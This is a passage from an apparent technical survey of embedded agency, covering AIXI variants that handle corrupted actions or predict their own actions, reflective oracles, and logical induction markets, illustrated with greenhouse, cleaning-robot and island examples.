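A game in a simulated grid world called Botworld raises a harder problem for AIXItl. A robot run by AIXItl has cargo worth $1 and meets a trader with cargo worth $100. The trader will swap only if the first eight memory registers of the robot's computer visibly commit the robot to handing over its cargo. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its output. It can promise to trade, but it can't rewrite the other registers to prove that it will, so it never gets the $100 cargo, however long it trains.

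The trader doesn't single out AIXItl, because any program that can rewrite its registers in the required way can make the trade. This answers the objection that somebody can always design a game to make a particular program lose. Orseau and Ring, for example, point out that an environment that can read an agent's code can give that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Wyeth proposes changing the Heating Up game so that the heat makes the hardware carry out the wrong decisions. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler version, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Suppose cleaning a contaminated room pays 10 and hitting the wall pays 0, and radiation turns half of the robot's decisions to clean into driving at the wall. The robot could instead clean a safe corridor for a certain 6. Four visits to the room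 might go like this:

| Visit | Action the robot chose | Action it carried out | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean | 10 |
| 2 | Clean | Hit the wall | 0 |
| 3 | Clean | Clean | 10 |
| 4 | Clean | Hit the wall | 0 |

The usual version of AIXI learns from the actions that the robot carried out, and correctly concludes that cleaning always gives a reward of 10 and hitting the wall always gives 0. It plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it plans to clean next time and therefore expects 10 from the room. It will keep going back for an average of 5 when it could have 6. It treats the crashes as if someone else had briefly taken over the controls, which would be no evidence about how the room works.

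### Recomputing what AIXI would have done

Wyeth and Hutter found a repair, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent works out from its percepts alone which actions it would have chosen so far. It then plans as if it had taken those actions, ignoring the ones it actually carried out. In the table, it learns from the second column instead of the third, so it treats the effect of the radiation as one of the environment's rules. It finds that choosing to clean yields 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so it values the room at 5 and goes to the corridor.

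The theorem behind the repair makes this exact. Let μ be an environment, and let f be a corruption rule that gives, for each action the agent might choose, the probability that each possible action is carried out. Let μ_f be an environment that applies f to each action it receives and then responds as μ would. Hardened AIXI, acting in μ with its actions corrupted by f, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary, uncorrupted AIXI acting in μ_f. The two therefore have the same expected reward.

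The proof is short. Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on the percepts, and given the same percepts, ordinary AIXI in μ_f makes the same choices. This is because the probability of the percepts is, in both cases, a sum over the same actions that f might produce. If f is computable and μ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, then μ_f is in the class too, and AIXI can learn about the corruption in the usual way.

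This suggests a way to train an agent to avoid anvils. Before giving it powerful tools, engineers could tamper with its hardware in small, reversible ways. The agent would learn that physical events can change the effects of its choices, and that these changes tend to reduce its reward. It could then infer that a falling anvil might change those effects permanently. The argument for this last step is informal and requires a very good physical approximation of AIXI.

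The theorem doesn't show that the agent will learn about the radiation before a crash destroys it, because the proof works for any deterministic policy, good or bad. It also covers only corrupted actions. If radiation flips bits in the stored percepts or disrupts the recalculation, the agent may be wrong about what it would have done.

Another open question is whether hardened AIXI would seek more computing power. The theorem assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices perfectly, but a real machine can only approximate them. With more computing power, the machine might recalculate an old choice, get a better answer, and classify its original action as corrupted. It could then conclude that computing power reduces corruption and try to get more. Wyeth has not been able to prove this, because the approximations may not converge steadily enough.

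### Predicting actions along with percepts

A more direct way to treat AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts, a version Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if one set of rules produced both. To evaluate an action, it assumes the action comes next and predicts which percepts are likely to follow.

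This means joint AIXI weighs a hypothesis by how well it predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI counts only the percepts. Suppose one hypothesis is that the controller opens the vent on hot days and keeps it shut on mild ones. If the controller considers opening the vent, that counts as evidence that today is hot, even before the thermometer reading arrives. An agent that uses its own choices as evidence in this way follows a form of evidential decision theory.

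Joint AIXI's actions come from a calculation outside its hypothesis class, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They build on results from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) about predicting some bits of a sequence when the others may follow no computable rule.

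In the simple test environment, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the percept repeats it. Yet for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts shrinks to zero. If the probability of the correct percept fell to 0.9 on 50 occasions, those occasions alone would reduce the probability of the series to about 0.005. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every percept perfectly. The probability it gives to the whole series therefore never falls below that hypothesis's initial weight.

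Normalizing the probabilities, which means rescaling them at every step so that they add up to 1, changes the result. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the percept 1 and 0.2 to the percept 0, normalization changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalization, the predictions converge to the correct percept in every deterministic environment in the class that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

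Together, the two results show that in the copying environment, joint AIXI kept giving the missing probability to the sequence stopping. Normalizing only removes the chance that no percept comes at all. If that is enough to make the predictions right, joint AIXI can't have been giving much probability to the wrong percept. Martin and colleagues interpret the probability that the sequence stops as the agent's probability of dying.

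Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave. It would choose its own actions, so it might never produce the sequence that defeats it. The positive result concerns only the percepts that follow the actions it takes, so an agent could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about a better action it never tries. The result also doesn't limit how long the learning takes. Researchers at MIRI had assumed that joint AIXI would fail, and developed reflective AIXI, which uses reflective oracles to include the agent in its own hypothesis class. Self-AIXI, another alternative, keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment.

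### An agent that is only bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring go much further than joint AIXI and give up the division between agent and environment. They do this in two steps. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can overwrite them, but an unlimited computer outside the environment still runs the code. A space-time-embedded agent loses the outside computer too, and the environment does all of its computing. One can picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which happens to hold the agent. The best agent is then

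```
π* = argmax V(π₁) over all initial contents π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)) over all πₜ
```

Here πₜ is whatever the agent's tape contains at step t, including code, memory and anything the world has written there. The function ρ gives the probability that the world will turn the earlier contents into πₜ. The utility u scores the history of the tape, and γₜ is the weight of step t, with the weights adding up to 1. The initial program is limited to l bits because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. The agent can grow beyond that limit later if the world allows it.

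The formula has only one maximum, at the beginning, whereas AIXI's has one for every remaining step of its life, each representing a free choice by a working AIXI. Here the programmers choose π₁ and the world determines everything after that, as when the greenhouse designers install a program at hour 0. An anvil, an overheated processor and a burst of radiation are ordinary events that change the tape, and ρ gives their probabilities.

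Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a small pattern, its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders. The heart may also drift out of its original square, after which it is hard to say where the agent ends and the world begins.

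Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves note that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does. The doubt seems fair, because the space-time formula ranks strings of bits without implying that the best one learns or plans. AIXI's formula, by contrast, describes a way of learning and planning, and people can prove theorems about how well it works. On an otherwise empty grid, a heart made of a two-by-two block of live cells survives forever by doing nothing, so it gets the highest possible score. Whether the best agent has to be intelligent depends on ρ, which Orseau and Ring say "we greatly lack insight into".

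## Can a program's hypotheses about the world include the program itself?

AIXI gives zero probability to every world that contains a working AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Adding harder environments doesn't close this gap by itself. Suppose the environments could consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop. An ideal predictor that weighs all these environments would still make forecasts that no program with the halting oracle could compute. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same gap reappears with every oracle whose answers are deterministic. To close it, the predictor needs an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use that same oracle.

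### What a reflective oracle answers

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define such a device. It serves programs that can flip coins, so each program has some probability of outputting 1. A query consists of the text of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. If M always stops and outputs either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
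- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

M can consult the oracle too. Each call is independent, so two identical queries can get different answers in the third case.

These answers let one program estimate another's output probabilities to any desired accuracy. Suppose the other program, M, outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1 for p = 0.5, 0 for p = 0.75 and 1 for p = 0.625, so the probability lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each further query halves the interval, and after ten queries it is less than 0.001 wide. The first program does not have to simulate M, which avoids the endless regress of two programs simulating each other.

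A contrary program D queries the oracle about whether D outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

1. If a is less than ½, D outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle must then answer 1 every time, which makes a equal to 1, a contradiction.
2. If a is greater than ½, D outputs 1 with probability below ½. The oracle must then answer 0 every time, which makes a equal to 0, also a contradiction.
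3. If a is exactly ½, D outputs 1 with probability ½. The oracle may then answer at random, so a = ½ is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The oracle is right about D's probabilities but doesn't predict which output D will produce.

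Oracle queries are not enough to build the contrary program that had no correct forecast, which opened the vent only if the forecast was at most ½. That program would have to distinguish a probability of exactly ½ from one just above it. This requires a query about the threshold ½, which the oracle can answer randomly when the probability is exactly ½.

### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on what the programs do and the programs' outputs depend on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this into a fixed-point problem. They consider an infinite table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. Two rules determine which tables count as revisions of a given table. The revised probability for each query must be one that the oracle's rules allow, given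 the program probabilities in the original table. The revised probability for each program is calculated from the program's next step and the original table. For example, if a program flips a fair coin and continues in one of two ways, its revised probability is the average of the original probabilities for the two continuations. A fixed point is a table that is one of its own allowed revisions, and any such table describes a reflective oracle.

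For the query about D, the revised answer is 1 if the old answer, a, is below ½ and 0 if a is above ½. At a = ½, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical line down to 0 at a = ½, and a horizontal line at height 0. This path has no gaps, so it must cross the diagonal where the old and new answers are equal, and it does so at ½. If the oracle couldn't randomize, the vertical part would be missing and the path would jump over the diagonal.

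The same argument works in many dimensions by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many. The theorem applies because every table has at least one revision, any mixture of two revisions of a table is also a revision of it, and when a sequence of tables and a sequence of their revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a revision of the limit of the tables. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't provide a way to compute one.

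In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can print guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to programs with more than two possible outputs.

At stage k, the procedure builds a table that gives each of the first k queries on a fixed list a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects the table if their outputs already violate the oracle's rules. If the table passes, the procedure looks for a slightly finer table for stage k + 1. If no finer table passes, it backs up and tries another. It can't run out of candidates, because at every stage, rounding off a true reflective oracle produces a table that passes. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the procedure backs up to it only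 finitely often, and its table eventually stops changing.

### How AIXI becomes one of its own hypotheses

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI. Its hypothesis class contains the worlds that programs can generate by flipping coins and consulting one fixed reflective oracle. These worlds include every computable world. The agent belongs to the class if it is also a program that consults the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show in detail how to write such an agent.

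The first difficulty is that some programs never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must treat the probability of a 1 as some number from 0.5 to 0.7 and give the rest to 0. This assigns the missing 0.2 to the two outputs, so the probabilities each hypothesis gives to 0 and 1 add up to 1.

The agent next needs to combine the hypotheses into one prediction. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that does this by querying the oracle, including with queries about the program's own text, which it obtains through the recursion theorem. For each hypothesis, the combined prediction ξ gives every history at least a certain fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and this fraction is the same for all histories. ξ is also a member of the hypothesis class, and programs that query the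 oracle can compute its forecasts to any accuracy. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor belongs to its own class too, but its forecasts are only limit computable.

Finally, the agent has to choose an action, and exact ties are as hard to detect as they are for ordinary AIXI. To get around them, reflective AIXI writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (V(open) − V(shut) + 1)

where V is the expected value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If opening the vent is worth 0.8 and keeping it shut is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent opens the vent. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may pick at random, which does no harm. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

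The whole agent is now a program that consults the oracle. A computable greenhouse run by this agent, or by several copies of it, is also such a program, so the agent assigns it a positive probability. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who have this property can learn to predict each other in a repeated game, but for 22 years nobody found a rich class of strategies for which it holds.

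Reflective oracles allow a program's hypotheses about the world to include the program itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply them to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. They prove that if players using these oracles know the rules but not each other's strategies, their play in the repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players care mostly about the current round, both eventually show heads about half the time.

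When the players don't know the game either, they may avoid experiments that seem too dangerous and never learn enough. The convergence proof for this case uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then temporarily follows the best policy under that hypothesis.

With a limit-computable oracle, reflective AIXI also has what Wyeth and Hutter call a stochastic anytime algorithm, a randomized procedure that can be stopped at any point to give its current best guess. This is a stronger computability result than anyone has proved for ordinary AIXI. However, the agent still plans as if it will control all of its later actions. It can represent a copy of itself elsewhere in the world, but its plans don't allow for outside interference, such as radiation, changing what it does later.

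### Choosing one action and predicting the rest

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions. For each action available now, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as the second mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

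The idea comes from a common method in machine learning. A program searches through many possible sequences of moves, and engineers train a faster model to imitate the choices that the search produces. Self-AIXI does without the search, but Meulemans and colleagues explain how it could still learn to plan far ahead. At first the self-model predicts mediocre later choices, and the agent improves on them by one step. Once the self-model has learned to predict these improved choices, choosing the best next action given these predictions amounts to planning two steps ahead. Further learning can extend this to three steps and more.

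The original analysis of Self-AIXI, by Catt and colleagues, made two assumptions that needed more support. The first was that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no class for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues supply one using reflective oracles. The second was, roughly, that the self-model doesn't predict much worse behaviour after actions the agent doesn't take than after its usual ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this fails for mixtures that use Solomonoff's weighting by simplicity.

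In 2025 Wyeth combined Self-AIXI with reflective AIXI to make self-reflective AIXI. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the whole history of actions and percepts, and it plans one step ahead. Like joint AIXI, it treats its own choices as evidence about the world. But with a reflective oracle, its hypothesis class includes the calculation that produces its actions, so the standard learning theorems apply to the history it produces.

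Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture over actions and percepts gives every history the same probability as separate mixtures do, up to a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about its actions and percepts can approximately learn that they are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they aren't.

The cleaning robot shows what the agent gains by predicting its later actions. Suppose the robot first decides whether to enter the contaminated room and then tries to clean it. Self-reflective AIXI predicts that radiation will keep making it hit the wall half the time, so it values entering at 5 and instead cleans the safe corridor, which is worth 6. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't need to recompute its past decisions.

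This works only when the corruption affects later actions. If entering and cleaning were a single action, the agent would evaluate it by assuming it had succeeded at both, and would still expect the full reward of 10. Wyeth accepts this limit because a decision theory is meant to identify the action an agent should want if it has control.

### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may predict bad ones. Wyeth illustrates this with an example suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

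Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans both steps, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A one-step planner values jumping at the probability that it will swim afterwards. If it estimates that probability at 0.3, it stays. It would swim if it were in the water, since swimming would then be the better action, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

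An agent built to assume that it will carry out its plans could not learn that radiation interferes with them, so Wyeth looked for a weaker condition. The theorem in the 2025 post stated that an agent in a deterministic environment does nearly as well as the best possible policy if it is almost certain of how the environment works and almost certain that it will keep choosing by the same one-step rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof can underestimate the value of actions that the agent doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, though a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

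The island example shows how the underestimate can arise. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it follows the one-step rule and that the rule leads it to stay. Jumping would contradict this hypothesis, so when the agent evaluates jumping, only the other 1% of its beliefs matters. If most of that 1% consists of hypotheses on which it jumps and sinks, jumping looks worse than staying, so the agent stays, as it expected. Raising its confidence to 99.9% would not fix this, because the remaining 0.1% could consist mostly of the same hypotheses.

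Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent plan further ahead as time passes. An agent that plans two steps treats both jumping and swimming as its own choices, so it jumps. They prove that agents eventually act almost optimally by their own beliefs if the planning horizon grows without limit and the hypothesis class meets certain conditions. But the agent again assumes that it controls its actions within the horizon.

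### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, as part of a framework they call embedded universal predictive intelligence. The framework's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate an agent's actions and its percepts in one sequence. An agent predicts the sequence with a mixture ρ of all these programs, and the programs may themselves contain agents that predict with ρ.

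A query to a reflective oracle names a particular program. The new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, takes queries about ρ, the agent's overall prediction, instead of about one hypothesis. Each query consists of the history so far, a possible next bit and a fraction p, and tests whether ρ gives that bit a probability greater than p. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

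Meulemans and colleagues prefer the reflective universal inductor partly because of how it treats programs that never stop. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to a program that outputs 1 and half to a program that runs forever. A reflective oracle can assign the second program any probability of outputting 1, so the mixture's probability of a 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1. In the reflective universal inductor, the second program contributes nothing, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this difference hardly matters for prediction if the true universe never gets stuck in a loop.

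The new oracle also has drawbacks. All agents that use it must have the same prior, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can have different ones. Each agent can consult the new oracle only a limited number of times per action, so the agent can plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an infinite future.

The framework leads to different behaviour when agents resemble each other. In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents hold the other player's choice fixed when they compare their own actions, so they defect. An embedded agent that expects its partner to make the same choice with probability 0.9 values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates. A preference for simple hypotheses naturally leads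 to such expectations, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's weighting always creates some such connection between an agent's policy and its environment.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the history

The standard learning theorems assume that some hypothesis in the class describes the whole history. An embedded agent may know a rule for only part of that history, such as how the greenhouse reacts to the vent, while something else determines when the vent opens. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn such rules.

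The simplest case is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits are arbitrary. This is the copying environment in which joint AIXI can fail, with the arbitrary bits as actions and the copies as percepts. Kusum's proof constructs a comparison hypothesis ν. For the copied bits, ν predicts the correct bit with certainty. For the arbitrary bits, it uses the same probabilities as the predictor ξ. Because a program can compute ξ's predictions with the oracle, ν belongs to the hypothesis class. For every history x, therefore,

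ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · ν(x)

where K is the length in bits of a description of the copying rule, plus a constant. The two sides contain the same factors for the arbitrary bits, so these cancel. What remains is that the probabilities ξ gave to the correct copied bits, multiplied together, never fall below 2⁻ᴷ. If K is 20, ξ can give a correct copied bit a probability of ½ or less at most 20 times. In the long run, the probability it gives to the correct bit approaches 1.

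The arbitrary bits can come from any source, computable or not. The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because programs can't compute its forecasts, so the corresponding ν might not be in the class.

Kusum extends the result to rules that involve chance. If each percept repeats the action with probability 0.9, the forecasts approach 0.9 with probability 1. If a rule gives only a range, such as a chance of condensation between 0.2 and 0.4, the forecasts approach that range. As with joint AIXI, the results cover only what follows actions the agent takes, so they don't help the agent that never jumps into the water.

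Another of Kusum's theorems concerns calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies. It holds for every sequence, including one where each bit is set to contradict the forecast. Suppose the next bit is 1 whenever the forecast probability of a 1 is at most ½, and 0 otherwise. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.49, a 1 would follow every one of them, which would violate calibration. The same reasoning rules out infinitely many forecasts above 0.51. The forecasts therefore settle near ½, and about half the bits are 1s, even though each forecast slightly favors the wrong bit.

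### The price of the oracle

Reflective oracles solve the problem they were built for by letting an ideal predictor give positive probability to a world that contains it. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest that this idealization helps separate the difficulties caused by limited computation from those caused by being part of the world. The island example illustrates the second kind, since the agent has unlimited computing power and still doesn't trust itself to swim.

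No real machine could run these agents. At stage 10 of the search for a limit-computable oracle, each of ten queries can have any of 1,025 probabilities, so there are about 10³⁰ possible tables. Later stages have far more, and the procedure never marks an answer as final.

There is also no single correct oracle. Suppose two gardeners are programs, and each comes to work if the oracle answers that the other will come with probability above ½. Under one reflective oracle both always come, under another neither does, and under a third each comes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle can determine how a group of agents coordinates. The agents must also all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players in the real world, though they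 consider it sensible for an agent predicting itself.

The choice of oracle can also affect what the agents know. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability distribution, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it available to programs. The oracle can use that distribution to fill in the output of a program that never stops.

These agents never benefit from thinking longer, which is the most serious omission for the greenhouse planner. The planner has to decide whether another hour of simulating the weather is worth the heat the computation will produce. Reflective AIXI has already taken every consequence of its hypotheses into account, so more time, a calculator or a notepad would not help it. Wyeth, who credits Demski with this point, no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain directly how an agent should use limited computing power, though studying approximations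 of AIXI might still help.

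## How can a program be uncertain about something its own code already settles?

Unlike reflective AIXI, a real planner gains from further thought. Suppose the designers test the controller in a simulated greenhouse before they install it. The simulation contains no chance events. A starting file sets the weather, and the controller's code determines every response, so the code and the file together settle whether the controller opens the vent at hour 50. The controller can hold both in memory and still not know whether it will open the vent, because finding out may require simulating all fifty hours.

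This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not computed. Thinking can remove it without any new observation, unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather. A time-limited proof search gives the controller a yes, a no or no answer, but to plan around hour 50 the controller needs something in between, such as a probability of 0.7. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to get such probabilities.

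### Why probability theory has no room for this uncertainty

If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Let A be the statement that the rehearsal uses this code and this file. If running this code with this file results in the vent opening at hour 50, then A implies that the vent opens at hour 50. A controller that is certain of A must therefore be certain that the vent opens then, even before it has calculated anything. The same rule applies to the controller's own next output.

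*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a mathematical truth is implied by any statement. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

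An obvious repair is to apply the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. But the repaired rule doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. Suppose a routine in the controller returns a single number. Until the controller has proved that the routine returns only one number, the rule lets it give 100% to "the routine returns 0" and 100% to "the routine returns 1", even if a thousand similar routines have each returned only one number.

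### A bookie with limited time

The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who violates them can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose the controller will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the vent opens, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it stays shut. A bookie who sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the controller loses 20 cents either way. The controller avoids this loss if its two prices add up to $1.

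However, they don't prevent every sure loss. If the code keeps the vent shut, a bookie who has already run the simulation can sell the controller the first bet for 60 cents and never pay anything. The code made that loss certain from the start. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every Dutch book of this kind.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the traditional argument implicitly assumes a bookie who knows exactly as much as the bettor. Losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. One can stipulate that both sides have observed the same ordinary facts, but there is no such clear boundary around what they know about computations, because some consequences of what one knows are easy to work out and others are hard.

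Logical induction therefore limits the bookie's computing time. The reasoner can lose money to a bookie who can compute anything, and some money to a fast one, but no fast betting program can win without limit while risking only a fixed sum. This seems the right way to weaken the argument, since a reasoner that keeps losing to such a program is missing a pattern it could have found.

### Sentences as assets

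The reasoner runs a market that trades shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, its current probability for φ, and must buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list on day n might contain everything that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

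A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, which sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any prices. Traders must be efficient, meaning the time they take on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also change continuously with the prices. A trader may buy more and more shares as a price falls from 51 to 49 cents, but it may not jump from selling to buying at exactly 50.

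To measure a trader's success before the truth is known, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems published so far. If W(φ) is 1 when φ is true in world W and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader bought on day i (negative if it sold), its net worth is

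```
Σ sᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))   over all days i up to n and all sentences φ
```

A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if the market paid out on each sentence only when its proof arrived, it would be a market in provability, and a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute would be worthless along with its negation. When shares are valued by worlds instead, the prices of the sentence and its negation can still add up to $1. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once a proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in total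 in every plausible world, although neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved.

### A market on the vent

Let "open" stand for the sentence that the controller opens the vent at hour 50 of the rehearsal, and "shut" for the sentence that it keeps the vent shut. At first the market prices "open" at $0.60 and "shut" at $0.55, so a trader that sells one share of each receives $1.15. As long as the theorem list doesn't rule out a world in which both sentences are true, the trader might owe $2 and lose 85 cents. Once the list includes a proof that exactly one is true, the trader owes exactly $1 and has made 15 cents. It can repeat this trade every day for as long as the prices add up to $1.15. To avoid exploitation, the market has to bring the sum to $1, and the trader can force this correction without any information about whether the vent opens.

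Other traders can supply knowledge of how often something happens. Suppose the designers start a new rehearsal each day, each with a different weather file and each too long to finish that day. The vent opens at hour 50 in 70% of them, and no efficient method can pick out a group of rehearsals with a different rate. If the market keeps pricing the sentences that predict this opening at 0.50, a trader can buy one share, wait for the rehearsal to finish, and buy another. It makes 20 cents per share on average, or about $20 over 100 shares. The price therefore has to approach 0.70. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any such sequence. In their example, the market comes to assign a 10% probability to the claim that a very late digit of π is a 7, assuming that nobody can efficiently predict the digits.

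Now suppose a trader finds a shortcut, such as that the vent opens whenever the file has a sunny morning on the third day. It buys open in those rehearsals and sells it in the rest, and the prices move close to 1 and 0 before the simulations finish. The price of open in one sunny rehearsal might go through these stages:

| What the market has taken into account | Price of open | Price of shut |
|---|---|---|
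| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Exactly one of the two is true | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| The vent opened in 70% of similar rehearsals | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The third morning is sunny | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| The simulation has finished | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are made up. The theorems guarantee what happens eventually over infinite sequences of sentences, but they don't guarantee that a particular sentence will pass through these stages in time.

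### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. It has three parts.

The first part sets prices that a single known trader can't profit from. If the trader would buy T(p) shares of a sentence at price p, the algorithm looks for a price that stays the same when it replaces p with p + T(p), cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose T(p) = 0.7 − p. At a price of 0.7 the trader buys nothing, so the price stays there. If the trader would buy at any price, the only stable price is $1, and nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1. Because orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees stable prices for any number of sentences at once. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to the stable prices that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world, so its total gains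 stay below $1.

The second part imposes a budget on any trader by scaling down its orders so that its net loss can never exceed b dollars in any plausible world.

The third part combines all the efficient traders into one firm. A program can list these traders by going through every pair of a program and a time limit, and stopping each program when its time runs out. For every k and b, the firm runs trader k with budget b and scales its trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, so each day's calculation is finite.

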